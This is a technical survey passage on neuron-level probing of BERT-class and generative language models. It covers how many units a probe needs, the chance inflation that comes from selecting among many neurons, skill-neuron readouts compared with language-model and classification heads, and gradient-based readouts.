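### How well random units do

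Retraining also greatly improves the results from the lowest-ranked units, as Dalvi and colleagues had already found in a recurrent translation network. On English part-of-speech tagging with masking, the top 10 percent of units scored 69.8 and the bottom 10 percent scored 15.8. After retraining, the gap narrowed, with scores of 89.1 and 80.6.

The difference is even smaller in BERT and RoBERTa. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues repeated the search with a margin of 1 point, then retrained the probe on the same number of random neurons and on the same number of the lowest-ranked neurons. They also tried the top neurons from a Probeless ranking, which compares label means.

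| Task and share of units kept | Model | All | Top | Random | Bottom | Top by Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 5% | BERT | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 95.5 |
| | RoBERTa | 96.7 | 96.5 | 94.4 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Semantic tagging, 5% | BERT | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| | RoBERTa | 93.1 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 90.0 |
| Chunking, 10% | BERT | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
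| | RoBERTa | 94.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 91.2 |

Classifiers built from the units ranked highest by probe weight score only 1.7 to 2.4 points higher than those built from randomly chosen units. The ranking is still useful, since on part-of-speech tagging in BERT, a classifier using random units makes 44 percent more errors than one using the top units. But the small gap shows that the skill is not confined to the top 5 percent of units.

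In three of the six rows, the top units by Probeless do worse than random units, and even worse than the other ranking's bottom units. Durrani and colleagues note only that their own ranking did better than Probeless on these tasks. Probeless probably does worse than random because it selects units that are nearly copies of each other, while a random selection is more varied.

Random units do well partly because these tasks require little beyond recognizing the word. In Dalvi and colleagues' data, giving every English word its most frequent tag was correct 91.6 percent of the time. Several hundred dimensions of almost any kind are probably enough to recognize common words. In multilingual BERT, the ranking made almost no difference for English part-of-speech tagging, where the top, random and bottom 5 percent of neurons all reached between 94.5 and 94.6 percent accuracy.

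Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared 30 dimensions with 100 and found that a good ranking matters more for small sets. Reports of how many units suffice should therefore always include the accuracy of the same number of randomly chosen units.

### Why syntax takes more units

Chunking needed two and a half times as many units as part-of-speech tagging, and CCG supertagging needed nearly four times as many. Durrani and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of syntax, which depends on relations between words that may be far apart.

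Their example sentence "Musharraf meets Vajpayee in the city of Islamabad" shows how part-of-speech and CCG labels differ. The part-of-speech label of "meets" is third-person singular present verb, which the form of the word nearly determines. Its CCG label is ((S\NP)/PP)/NP (leaving out a mark for declarative sentences), which describes a verb that takes an object and a prepositional phrase on its right and a subject on its left. If the sentence ended at "Vajpayee", the part of speech would stay the same but the CCG label would change. To predict the CCG label, a probe has to find information about several neighbouring phrases in the vector of one word, and that information may well be spread over more dimensions than the part of speech is.

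The number of labels could instead explain why CCG supertagging needs more dimensions, but not why chunking does, since chunking has only half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging. CCG supertagging has 1,272 labels to distinguish, and the ranking algorithm increases the number of dimensions further because it takes the highest-weighted dimensions of every label in turn. If each CCG label had a different top dimension, the list would contain 1,272 dimensions before any label's second was added.

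The weaker penalties on the probe's weights for CCG supertagging may also be a cause. Chunking fits this explanation, because its λ₁ of 0.0001 lies between those for part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging. Tasks with weaker penalties therefore use more units, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the penalties from that of syntax. Repeating the comparison with the same penalties for all four tasks would help.

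The number of neurons kept also depends on the margin. With δ = 2, the counts fall to 250 for part-of-speech and semantic tagging, 600 for chunking and 698 for CCG supertagging. For CCG supertagging, the last 800 units added only 0.6 points. A fixed margin is also stricter for harder tasks. A margin of half a point allows about 13 percent more errors than the full probe makes on part-of-speech tagging, but only about 6 percent more on CCG supertagging.

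These counts are rough. The 250 units for part-of-speech tagging reached 93.7 percent on the test set, 2.3 points below the full probe and outside the margin, which can easily happen when k is chosen on other examples. The 2023 search needed about 500 units for the same task, more than the 400 from 2020, even though its margin was twice as wide. Syntax consistently needed more units than word-level categories, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

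Within a task, some labels also seem to need fewer units than others. In 2023, Durrani and colleagues found that determiners and numbers accounted for as few as 10 units of the minimal set, while nouns and verbs accounted for many more. They explain this by noting that nouns and verbs occur in more varied contexts. But these counts come from the probe's weights. Showing that 10 units are enough to recognize determiners would require retraining a classifier on those 10 alone.

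### Counting by information instead of accuracy

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found a much lower number. About 35 of the 768 dimensions in the last layer of multilingual BERT held most of the information they could find, on average over 36 languages and all grammatical attributes. For fastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word, about 10 of 300 dimensions were enough.

They looked for the point where further dimensions add little to the estimated information, rather than setting an accuracy margin. Because the estimate can fall as dimensions are added, they reported the highest estimate from any subset of each set of dimensions, so the curve can only rise or stay level. They also stopped at 50 dimensions, so the answer could not have been higher than 50.

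The Gaussian probe was little or no more accurate with all 768 dimensions than with 50. However, it fits the full vector poorly, so a linear probe might have gained more from the remaining dimensions.

The gap between 35 and 400 also has simpler causes. An attribute such as grammatical number has two or three values in most languages, whereas part-of-speech tagging has 44 labels. The Gaussian method also searches a single layer and avoids near-copies, while a ranking by weights across 13 sets of vectors can easily include them. The two counts are almost the same share of their totals, 4.6 percent of 768 and 4.0 percent of 9,984, but this is probably a coincidence.

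A classifier can make an easy distinction fairly well with very few dimensions. For example, two dimensions of multilingual BERT largely separate the English present and past tense. On average across all attributes, though, BERT's dimensions captured much more of the information as their number rose from 2 to 10 and then to 50. With 2 dimensions, fastText captured about twice as much of the information as BERT, and with 50 the two were nearly equal.

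### When one unit is enough

The best-known case of one unit being enough for a classifier comes from a recurrent network, which reads a text from left to right and updates one vector as it goes. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained such a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They fitted logistic regressions with an L1 penalty to its final state and found that one unit contributed far more than the others. That unit's values on IMDB film reviews form two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive.

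A threshold on a single unit classified 92.30 percent of the IMDB test reviews correctly. A logistic regression on all 4,096 units reached 92.88 percent, which is 0.58 points higher. The top-k procedure would therefore stop at k = 1 with a margin of 1 point, but continue with a margin of 0.5 points.

Radford and colleagues conclude that nearly everything the network retains about sentiment is in that one neuron's value. The comparison supports this only for information that a linear classifier can extract from the final state. The network was also trained only on reviews, where predicting the next words depends heavily on whether the writer is pleased, while BERT and RoBERTa were trained on much more varied text. The best RoBERTa neuron found by Wang and colleagues was almost as accurate on IMDB, but only with a tuned prompt.

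*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tests more systematically how often one neuron is enough. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models generate text from left to right, so they are not encoders, but their neurons are feed-forward neurons as defined here. The method, called sparse probing, selects k neurons for each layer and each of over 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is French or a token is a plural noun, and retrains a logistic regression on them.

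Most of these features are rare, so a probe that always answers no would be highly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Looking at precision and recall separately helps to interpret a neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on every French word and no others, and we probe for French nouns, which make up a quarter of those words. Recall is 1, precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.4. High recall with low precision means that the neuron responds to something more general than the feature, or to several unrelated things. If precision is high and recall is low, it responds to something narrower.

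The number of neurons needed depends on the layer and the feature. In the middle layers, single neurons seem to be dedicated to broad properties of the text, such as being Python code. In the early layers, a combination of neurons represents a feature such as the compound "social security", and each of these neurons also responds to many unrelated word sequences. A small combination can still identify the compound. For example, if one neuron responds to "social security" and "prime number", and another to "social security" and "orange juice", only "social security" activates both.

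Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. Some features acquired a dedicated neuron as the models grew, and others split into finer features with their own neurons, but many showed no clear trend. So we cannot infer how many neurons to keep in a large model from the number that works in a small one.

The choice of negative examples also affects k. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if we look for a politician neuron by contrasting politicians with random words, a neuron for people in general would also score well. A neuron for anything political would score well if we contrasted politicians only with other people. A film-review classifier has the same problem if, for example, most of the negative examples are horror films.

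### Redundancy in sentence tasks

Small sets also seem to be enough for labeling whole sentences, based on the available figures. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) reports that at least 92 percent of the units in BERT and XLNet (a model of similar size) can be removed for a single downstream task. The paper's selection method kept 97 percent of the performance with at most 10 percent of the units. Keeping 97 percent of the performance is a looser standard than a margin of half a point. If the full set of units reaches 90 percent accuracy, 97 percent of that is 87.3, a loss of 2.7 points.

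One reason for the redundancy may be how BERT represents whole texts. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT and analysed the vector for the marker that opens each text, taken after the extra layer BERT applies to it. The dimensions were so strongly correlated that a single direction accounted for over half of the variance, and three for 76 percent. A few dimensions would therefore reproduce most of the variation in this vector.

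Nikolaev and Padó found that the main directions were related to sentence length and to features such as opening quotation marks, with little sign of systematic meaning. The difference between positive and negative reviews could lie in the small remaining part of the variance. A few dimensions would then capture most of the vector but fail to predict the label, so the ranking has to use labels.

Another approach is to replace the neurons with sparse autoencoder features before selecting which to keep. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that one feature can replace many polysemantic neurons. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests these features as inputs to sparse probes. The fair comparison is with a logistic regression on all the original activations, because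 the autoencoder requires additional training. The comparison also needs difficult datasets, because nearly every score on the easiest ones in that study is 1.000, which leaves no room for one method to beat another.

Keeping only a few units shrinks the probe much more than it reduces total computation. For part-of-speech tagging, going from 9,984 to 400 units cuts the probe from about 439,000 weights to 17,600, but the encoder, with its 110 million weights, still has to run. The saving is substantial only if all the chosen units are in the lower layers, because the upper layers can then be skipped. In BERT, however, the top units for every task are spread over all layers.

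### Accuracy from chance alone

Choosing among tens of thousands of neurons inflates accuracy by chance in the same way as choosing the best of 127 prompt tokens, but more strongly. To see how much this matters, suppose we assign labels to sentences by flipping a coin. Every neuron's true accuracy is then 50 percent. On n examples, its measured accuracy varies around that value with a standard error of

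0.5 / √n

which is 3.5 points for 200 examples. Among 36,864 independent neurons, each read in its better direction, the best will typically be about 4.3 standard errors above one half:

best accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.5 / √n

For 200 examples, this gives about 65 percent. Combining several neurons that scored well by chance inflates the figure further, as the last column of the table shows for a simple majority vote. All figures are for the examples used to select the neurons.

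| Examples | Best neuron | Vote of the ten best neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 89% |
| 200 | 65% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 65% |
| 13,470 | 52% | 54% |

With 200 examples, a vote of the hundred best neurons would be right about 99 percent of the time, even if the labels had nothing to do with the text. Real neurons are correlated, which lowers these figures slightly. If the network had only 1,000 independent neurons, the best one would reach about 62 percent on 200 examples. Searching over 127 prompt tokens as well would raise the best neuron's accuracy to about 69 percent with a single prompt.

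The error is negligible with SST-2's 13,470 development sentences but serious for small datasets, where a readout with few fitted parameters is most attractive.

A separate test set reveals the error. The neuron that scored 65 percent on the 200 selection examples will score about 50 percent on new ones, and so will the vote of a hundred neurons that scored 99 percent. The test set also needs to be large. With 1,000 test sentences and an accuracy of 90 percent, the standard error is 0.95 points, so a half-point difference from the full probe is hard to detect. Comparing both classifiers on the same sentences helps, since only sentences that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If there are 40 such sentences, the standard error of the difference is about 0.6 points.

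To check the whole procedure, we can shuffle the existing labels among the examples, repeat the ranking, the choice of k and the fitting, and record the selection and test accuracies. After 100 shuffles, we know what accuracy the search can achieve by luck. If the best neuron has 66 percent accuracy on the real labels and the shuffled runs range from 62 to 69 percent, there is no evidence that it detects anything.

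The test accuracies of the shuffled runs should be close to 50 percent when the two labels are equally common. If they are higher, information has leaked from the test set into the selection. A common mistake is to rank the neurons on all the data and split it afterwards. With 400 examples and random labels, the best neuron would reach about 61 percent on the full set, and about the same on the half later set aside for testing. Without the shuffled runs, the mistake would go unnoticed, because the test accuracy would match the accuracy found during selection.

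For neurons read from a tuned prompt, shuffling the labels after prompt tuning checks only the selection of neurons. To check the prompt too, we have to shuffle the labels first and tune a new prompt on each shuffled set, which takes far more computation. Either way, we must never tune the prompt on the test sentences, because it could then carry their labels into the activations.

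## Neuron readouts compared with language-model heads and classification heads

A neuron readout is an alternative to the pretrained language-model head and to a trained classification head. Wang and colleagues compared it with the language-model head on seven tasks, using RoBERTa-base and five rounds of prompt tuning per task.

The neuron readout used the top neuron for binary tasks and the two-neuron logistic regression for three-label tasks. The table shows accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over the five trials.

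| Task | Labels | Top neuron or neurons | Prompt tuning, language-model head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 91.6 ± 0.3 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | −0.2 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 2 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 91.6 ± 0.5 | +0.4 |
| Tweet (sentiment) | 3 | 56.0 ± 3.2 | 70.0 ± 0.2 | −14.0 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 3 | 74.7 ± 2.5 | 76.8 ± 1.8 | −2.1 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 2 | 86.0 ± 0.4 | 85.7 ± 0.7 | +0.3 |
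| AG News (topics) | 2 of 4 | 98.9 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | +0.1 |
| DBpedia (topics) | 2 of 14 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 99.7 ± 0.1 | +0.1 |

On the five binary tasks, a single neuron scores within half a point of the language-model head. The two topic tasks add little support for this result, because having only two labels makes them so easy that almost any reasonable method would score about the same.

The 2.1-point gap on MNLI could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.4 points if we treat the trials as independent.

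Tweet is the clear exception, although Wang and colleagues describe the neurons as comparable to prompt tuning on all seven tasks. The two neurons score 8 points above the likely floor of 48 percent, while the language-model head scores 22 points above it.

Having three labels cannot be the whole reason, because MNLI also has three and the same construction works well on it. Two neurons may be too few for Tweet. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept only the top 2 percent of neurons in RoBERTa's upper nine layers active, fixed the rest in those layers at their average activations and tuned new prompts. The language-model head still reached 69.0 percent on Tweet. The attention layers and the lower three layers were left intact, so a regression on the same neurons might not reach 69 percent, but the result makes a regression on 10 or 100 neurons the obvious next thing to try.

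### Which examples the accuracies come from

A difference of 0.2 points is meaningful only if both methods classified the same sentences. For the binary tasks, Wang and colleagues report the top neuron's predictivity, which they define on the development set, as its accuracy. They do not say which set they used for the prompt-tuning column, or which examples they used to fit and test the logistic regressions.

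The scripts in *Skill Neuron* save every neuron's accuracy on both the development set and the test set. The example command for selecting neurons uses the development file, but the published figures could have come from either file.

For SST-2, the development set is 13,470 sentences from the original training data, and the test set is the 872 sentences that the benchmark's publishers released for validation. An accuracy near 92 percent has a standard error of 0.9 points on 872 sentences. If the neuron's accuracy was measured on the development set and the head's on the test set, the true difference on SST-2 could easily be a point or more in either direction. The 14-point difference on Tweet is far too large to explain this way.

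Choosing the best neuron on the development set makes little difference with so many examples. Choosing when to stop tuning on that set also makes little difference, though it slightly favours the head.

Anyone who reruns the code can remove the doubt by choosing the neuron from the development file, looking up its accuracy in the test file, and measuring the language-model head on the same test sentences with the same prompt.

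### What equal accuracy means after tuning

The neuron and the head depend on the same soft prompt, so the training that produces the head's accuracy also shapes what the neuron responds to. Equal accuracy would therefore not show that the neuron is an independent classifier, even if both were tested on the same sentences.

On SST-2, the neuron may be about as accurate as the head because both reflect a single prediction computed by the tuned network, or because the neuron responds to different information that happens to predict sentiment about as well. We can distinguish these explanations by counting the sentences on which the neuron and the head disagree.

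The neuron is wrong on 8.4 percent of sentences and the head on 8.2 percent. If the neuron repeats the head's mistakes wherever it can, they disagree on only 0.2 percent of sentences. If their mistakes are independent, the rate is

0.916 × 0.082 + 0.084 × 0.918 = 0.152

or about 15 percent. If they never make the same mistake, it is 16.6 percent. All three cases are compatible with the published accuracies, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often the two agree. A low rate would mean that the neuron is a convenient place to read the model's own answer. A high rate would mean that combining the neuron with the head could beat either one.

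The neuron's small leads on IMDB and QNLI do not prove that it is independent of the head either. The head chooses the more probable label word, while the neuron's threshold is its average activation on the training set. Suppose the head's score is the log of the probability ratio between "Positive" and "Negative", and it gives two positive sentences scores of 5 and 3 and two negative ones scores of 1 and −1. Choosing the more probable word puts the threshold at zero, which misclassifies one negative sentence. A threshold at the average score, 2, gets all four right. A neuron with the same information as the head would therefore beat it here only because of where its threshold is.

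An untuned prompt avoids the circularity. With a hand-written prompt, the best SST-2 neuron reached 83.3 percent accuracy, but Wang and colleagues do not give the language-model head's accuracy with the same prompt, which would be the natural comparison. If the head did much worse, reading the neuron would give access to a skill that the pretrained model has but does not express through its label words.

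### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between a neuron readout and an output head should meet four conditions:

1. Both methods have the same labelled examples, including those used for choosing neurons, thresholds and stopping points.
2. Both read the same network with the same prompt, or each receives the same amount of tuning.
3. Both classify the same test examples, which played no part in any earlier step.
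4. The labels and computation spent on selecting neurons count as part of the readout's cost.

The first condition applies to threshold fitting as well as the number of examples. If the readout may fit its threshold to the data, the head should also be allowed to adjust the point where it switches from one label word to the other. A second useful control is a logistic regression on the final vector at the hidden position, fitted to the same labels. It shows whether a few selected neurons offer anything that vector does not.

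The fourth condition matters because the published ranking of neurons uses five tuned prompts, while the language-model head needs only one. With five prompts, the head could also take a majority vote over five predictions for each sentence, which might well be more accurate than any single prompt. A fair test would compare the neurons with that vote, or rank the neurons using only one prompt.

When labels are scarce, choosing neurons also leaves fewer examples for training. Someone with 500 labelled reviews might use 200 to choose neurons, leaving 300 to train the prompt. Prompt tuning needs a few examples to decide when to stop, but far fewer than a search through 36,864 neurons does.

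Replacing the head with the readout also saves little computation, because the head can score just the two label words and skip the other 50,000 words in the vocabulary.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues nearly meets the second condition, since both methods use prompts tuned in the same way. Whether it meets the third is unknown, and it does not meet the fourth.

### Gradients in place of activations

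A readout can also use a neuron's influence on the answer instead of its activation. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2025) measured how the probability of an answer changes when a feed-forward neuron's activation changes, and predicted the correct answer from these rates of change.

Zhao and colleagues first shifted a single neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct word for one factual question at each step. For shifts of up to 2, the relation was close to a straight line (a correlation of at least 0.95) for 92 percent of the sampled neurons in BERT-base and 97 percent in the generative model Llama2-7B, but only 65 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, another generative model. They call the slope of this line the neuron empirical gradient.

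Measuring a slope takes 100 runs of the model for each neuron and question, so they estimate it from the ordinary gradient, which backpropagation computes for all neurons at once:

g = (∂p/∂a) × sign(a)

Here p is the probability of the answer and a is the neuron's activation. The estimates correlate with the measured slopes at 0.9998 in BERT-base and 0.81 in Llama2-7B. In Llama2-7B, the estimate takes 0.16 seconds per question, compared with 19 seconds for the integral that Dai and colleagues used to find neurons for single facts.

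The factor sign(a) is puzzling because, for small shifts, the slope of p against a is ∂p/∂a by definition. The factor makes sense if a positive shift means moving the activation further from zero, which lowers a negative activation. That reading would also explain why the gradient without this factor correlates at −0.89 with the measured slopes in BERT-base, if most of the activations there are slightly negative.

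To build a classifier, Zhao and colleagues compute a gradient for each possible answer to a question. They tested three kinds of classifier:

- Polar-Probe uses only whether each gradient is positive or negative.
- Magn-Probe uses the answer for which a neuron's gradient is highest or lowest.
- Tree-Probe feeds the answer with the highest gradient, for every neuron, into a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote).

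Suppose the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. On 80 percent of the training questions, one neuron has a higher gradient for the correct answer than for the wrong one. Magn-Probe then records that the higher gradient indicates the correct answer for this neuron. On a new question, the neuron's gradient is 0.02 for "yes" and −0.02 for "no", so it counts as a vote for "yes". The classifier ranks the neurons by how consistently their gradients indicate the correct answer and combines the votes of the top ones, using validation data to choose how many to include.

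### Accuracy on MCEval8K

Zhao and colleagues built MCEval8K, a benchmark for these classifiers with 22 multiple-choice tasks in six groups: linguistic labels, content classification, inference, facts, self-reflection (detecting toxic, stereotyped or false text) and multilingual tasks. Every answer is a single token. Each task has 8,000 questions, except for one with 4,230. Most tasks use 6,000 questions for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The correct answer appears equally often in each position, so always choosing the same option gives no advantage.

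All the models tested on it are generative. BERT appears only in the experiments on linear relations, so the results provide no direct evidence about skill neurons in encoders.

Zhao and colleagues compared Magn-Probe with activation-based classifiers modelled on those of Wang and colleagues, and with the model's highest-probability answer. The table shows their results, in percent, averaged over the four models for which all three figures exist: Llama3.2-3B, Llama2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

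| Task (number of options) | Model's own choice | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NER, names of people, places and organizations (4) | 66.1 | 69.7 | 70.7 |
| AG News, topics (4) | 71.7 | 86.2 | 76.1 |
| PAWS, paraphrases (2) | 52.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| CSQA, commonsense questions (5) | 65.1 | 71.1 | 72.1 |
| HaluEval, false statements in dialogue (2) | 62.0 | 81.0 | 78.4 |
| mLAMA, facts in five languages (4) | 65.7 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
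| All six | 63.8 | 77.1 | 75.2 |

Both kinds of neuron classifier were more accurate than the model's own predictions in all 24 combinations of model and task. Activations did better than gradients in 15 combinations, worse in eight, and tied in one.

Zhao and colleagues argue that gradients are better for tasks that require knowledge, such as CSQA and mLAMA. Gradients lead on these tasks in three of the four models, but the average leads of 1.0 and 0.4 points are smaller than the standard error, which is 1.4 points for an accuracy of 70 percent on 1,000 questions. They also argue that activations work less well on tasks with several options, because one threshold can only separate two groups. But activations lead by 10 points on AG News, which has four options.

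Magn-Probe beat Llama2-7B's own choice on 21 of the 22 tasks, both with and without solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy averaged 58.9 percent without examples and 64.1 percent with them, compared with 45.2 percent and 51.0 percent for the model's own choice. The exception was IMDB, where the model's own choice was right about 97 percent of the time and Magn-Probe was 0.1 points behind.

These leads of 13 or 14 points contrast with the near-equal accuracies in RoBERTa, but the language-model heads had different amounts of labelled data. Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for the RoBERTa head on tens of thousands of labelled examples. In the MCEval8K experiments, the head received an instruction and at most a few solved examples, while the classifiers on Llama2-7B learned from thousands of labels. The MCEval8K comparison therefore fails the first condition, and part of the lead comes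 from those labels.

Some of the head's low scores suggest that a small correction would help it a lot. On PAWS, two of the models scored exactly 50.0 percent, the score a model gets by giving the same answer to every question. On a task that asks which of three sentences contains no stereotype, Llama2-7B scored 11 percent, far below the 33 percent expected from guessing. A score that low means the output distinguishes the sentences but ranks wrong ones higher. Magn-Probe reached 73 percent on the task, but a correction fitted to the model's output probabilities might have achieved much of that improvement.

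### Why gradients contain the model's own answer

Gradient features are not independent of the language-model head, because they include the probabilities that the head produces. Let s_j be the rate at which the activation changes the score of option j before the head turns scores into probabilities. Then

∂p_j/∂a = p_j (s_j − Σ p_k s_k)

where the sum runs over all options, if we ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The first factor is the option's own probability, so an option that the model considers unlikely has a small gradient unless the neuron affects it strongly.

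A neuron with a positive activation might change the scores of three options at fixed rates of 1, 0.9 and −1. If the model gives the options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients are 0.154, 0.024 and −0.178, so the neuron's vote is for the first option, which has the highest gradient. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the gradients become 0.054, 0.119 and −0.173, and the vote is for the second option. The vote changes only because the model's preference changes, since the neuron's effect on the scores is the same in both cases.

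With two options, the probabilities add up to nearly 1, so a change that raises one lowers the other by almost the same amount. This arithmetic, more than anything specific to paraphrases, explains why Zhao and colleagues found gradients of opposite sign for "yes" and "no" in 97 percent of neurons on PAWS, with a correlation of −0.9996.

The factor sign(a) makes the gradient classifier depend on the activation as well. A neuron in the last layer raises the score of "yes" relative to "no" at nearly the same rate on every question, so its ordinary gradient would nearly always favour the same answer. Multiplying by sign(a) reverses the vote whenever the activation is negative. For such a neuron, the gradient classifier therefore amounts to an activation readout with a threshold of zero, which may be one reason the two methods are only about a point apart on PAWS.

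A gradient readout also depends on the particular answer words. On PAWS, the neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected with one prompt worked almost as well after the instructions were reworded or the solved examples replaced, but much less well when the possible answers changed, for instance from "yes" and "no" to "a" and "b". Predictivity rankings from activations stayed similar when Wang and colleagues changed the label words, although they tuned a new prompt each time. A gradient readout also takes more compute, since it needs a backward pass for every option in addition to the forward pass.

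The results for Tree-Probe are hard to believe. Without solved examples, it scored exactly 100 percent on eight of the 22 tasks, while the other two classifiers have no such scores. One of the eight was predicting the number of stars from the text of an Amazon review, where even a careful human reader would make mistakes. Another was choosing the year in which a fact was true, where the model's own choice was right 24 percent of the time and guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. On IMDB, a much easier task, Tree-Probe reached 97 percent. A data-handling error, such as test questions or their answers leaking into training, is a more likely explanation than perfect skill.

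### Language-model head or classification head

The language-model head and the classification head are more alike than their names suggest. For two label words, the language-model head's preference for "Positive" over "Negative" is

g(h)·(e_pos − e_neg) + b_pos − b_neg

where h is the final vector at the hidden position, g is a small pretrained layer, e_pos and e_neg are the vectors for the two words, and the b terms are constants. This is a linear classifier on g(h), and its weights come from pretraining. A classification head is also linear in the simplest case, but its weights start at random values and it usually reads the vector at the marker that opens the text.

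With enough training of the whole network, either a language-model head or a classification head can learn to separate the labels, so the choice should matter most when there are few labelled examples. Le Scao and Rush tested this in 2021 by fine-tuning encoders with each kind of head under equal conditions, across many tasks and amounts of data. The classification head often needed hundreds more labelled examples to match the language-model head with its prompt.

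*It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) makes a stronger claim for the language-model head. The researchers started with the large version of ModernBERT, an encoder with 395 million weights and more varied training data than the original BERT. They trained it to answer instructions with a single word or letter through its language-model head. For example, the input might contain a question, four numbered or lettered choices and a hidden position for the answer, which the head fills in with "B".

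Clavié and colleagues took their training data from FLAN, a collection of hundreds of language datasets rewritten as instructions. Of its 396 million examples, 120 million have one-token answers. The team limited how many of these came from any one dataset and removed some datasets they wanted to use for testing, which left 20 million.

According to Clavié and colleagues, the resulting model matches or beats classification heads after fine-tuning on news topics, entailment, forum posts and emotions. The gains are larger on tasks with finer distinctions between labels. They note that earlier prompt-based methods often did worse than classification heads, and their accuracy could vary a lot between label words with similar meanings. A classification head has no label words, so it avoids this problem.

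Comparing the heads alone requires both to start from the same encoder weights. An encoder already trained on 20 million answered instructions may be better prepared for a new classification task whichever head it uses. Fitting a classification head to the instruction-trained encoder as well would separate the benefit of the language-model head from that of the extra training.

Training details also had large effects. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four choices per question, accuracy was 37.1 percent when every training example hid only the answer. Replacing a fifth of the examples with ordinary pretraining raised it to 41.8 percent. A programming mistake produced a version in which a fifth of the examples had many hidden words, all with the same meaningless label, and accuracy rose to 43.1 percent. Clavié and colleagues repeated this result with several random seeds and suspect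 that the dummy examples keep the model from fitting the answers too closely. Differences of this size could easily outweigh the effect of the choice of head.

The results do not carry over directly to the encoders in which researchers have studied skill neurons. The same recipe worked noticeably less well on RoBERTa-large and on another encoder with less varied training data. For a BERT-class encoder, it is safer to rely on the older conclusion that the language-model head is a good choice when labels are scarce and a classification head is at least as convenient when there are thousands.

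### The missing comparison with a fine-tuned head

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compare a neuron readout with the standard method, a fully fine-tuned classification head. Their results therefore don't show how much accuracy someone would lose by using a few neurons instead.

Indirect evidence suggests that skill neurons lose some accuracy compared with full training in small encoders. Prompt tuning fell short of full training in the smaller T5 models that Lester and colleagues tested. If it also does so in RoBERTa-base, the neuron falls short too, because it only matches prompt tuning. The loss would probably be greater on Tweet, where the neurons are 14 points below prompt tuning.

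Devlin and colleagues found that a frozen BERT nearly matched full fine-tuning on named-entity recognition. Freezing the encoder therefore need not reduce performance much, but their classifier used whole layers rather than a few neurons.

A direct test would compare at least four systems using the same encoder and labels: a fine-tuned classification head, a prompt-tuned language-model head, a regression on the full final vector of the frozen encoder, and a readout from the top neurons. The neurons should come from the frozen encoder because fine-tuning would shape the neurons and the head together, which would recreate the problem with tuned prompts.

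IMDB would suit this test better than SST-2. If two classifiers disagree on 5 percent of the examples and have similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.05 / n)

The standard error of the accuracy is about 0.8 points on the 872 test sentences of SST-2 and 0.14 points on the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB. The latter is small enough that a real loss of half a point would be detectable.

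## Testing whether the model uses the selected neurons

A neuron can predict a label perfectly without affecting the model's answer. Suppose two feed-forward neurons always have the same activation, high on positive reviews and low on negative ones, but the second neuron's output weights are all zero. They have the same predictivity and work equally well in a readout, but the model can use only the first. Changing the first neuron's activation changes the token's vector and may change the answer, while changing the second's has no effect.

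Researchers have tested whether a model uses its top neurons by adding noise to them, freezing all the others, setting activations to zero, and shifting activations towards the values typical of another label.

### Noise in ranked and random order

Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt for RoBERTa-base, then measured the accuracy of the language-model head as they added Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to a growing share of the feed-forward neurons. They started with the most predictive neurons, then repeated the test with the neurons in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell faster when the most predictive neurons received noise first.

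They also disturbed neurons in the order of their predictivity for a different task. Accuracy on Tweet fell much faster when they used the rankings from SST-2 and IMDB, which are also sentiment tasks, than when they used rankings from other types of task. They measured this effect by the area between two accuracy curves:

importance = ∫ (A_random(r) − A_ranked(r)) dr

Here r is the share of neurons disturbed, A_random is the accuracy when they are disturbed in random order, and A_ranked is the accuracy when they are disturbed in order of the other task's ranking. Suppose accuracy starts at 70 percent. As r rises to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, accuracy falls to 68, 66 and 64 percent in random order, and to 60, 52 and 46 percent in ranked order. The gaps are 0, 8, 14 and 18 points, and the area between the curves is about 3.1. A ranking that is no better than random has an importance of zero.

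Rankings from tasks of the same type had the highest importance. However, Wang and colleagues report importance as z-scores. For each evaluated task, they subtracted the average importance over all rankings and divided by the standard deviation. Importances of 2, 3 and 4 give the same z-scores as 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the z-scores show which rankings matter most but not how much they matter.

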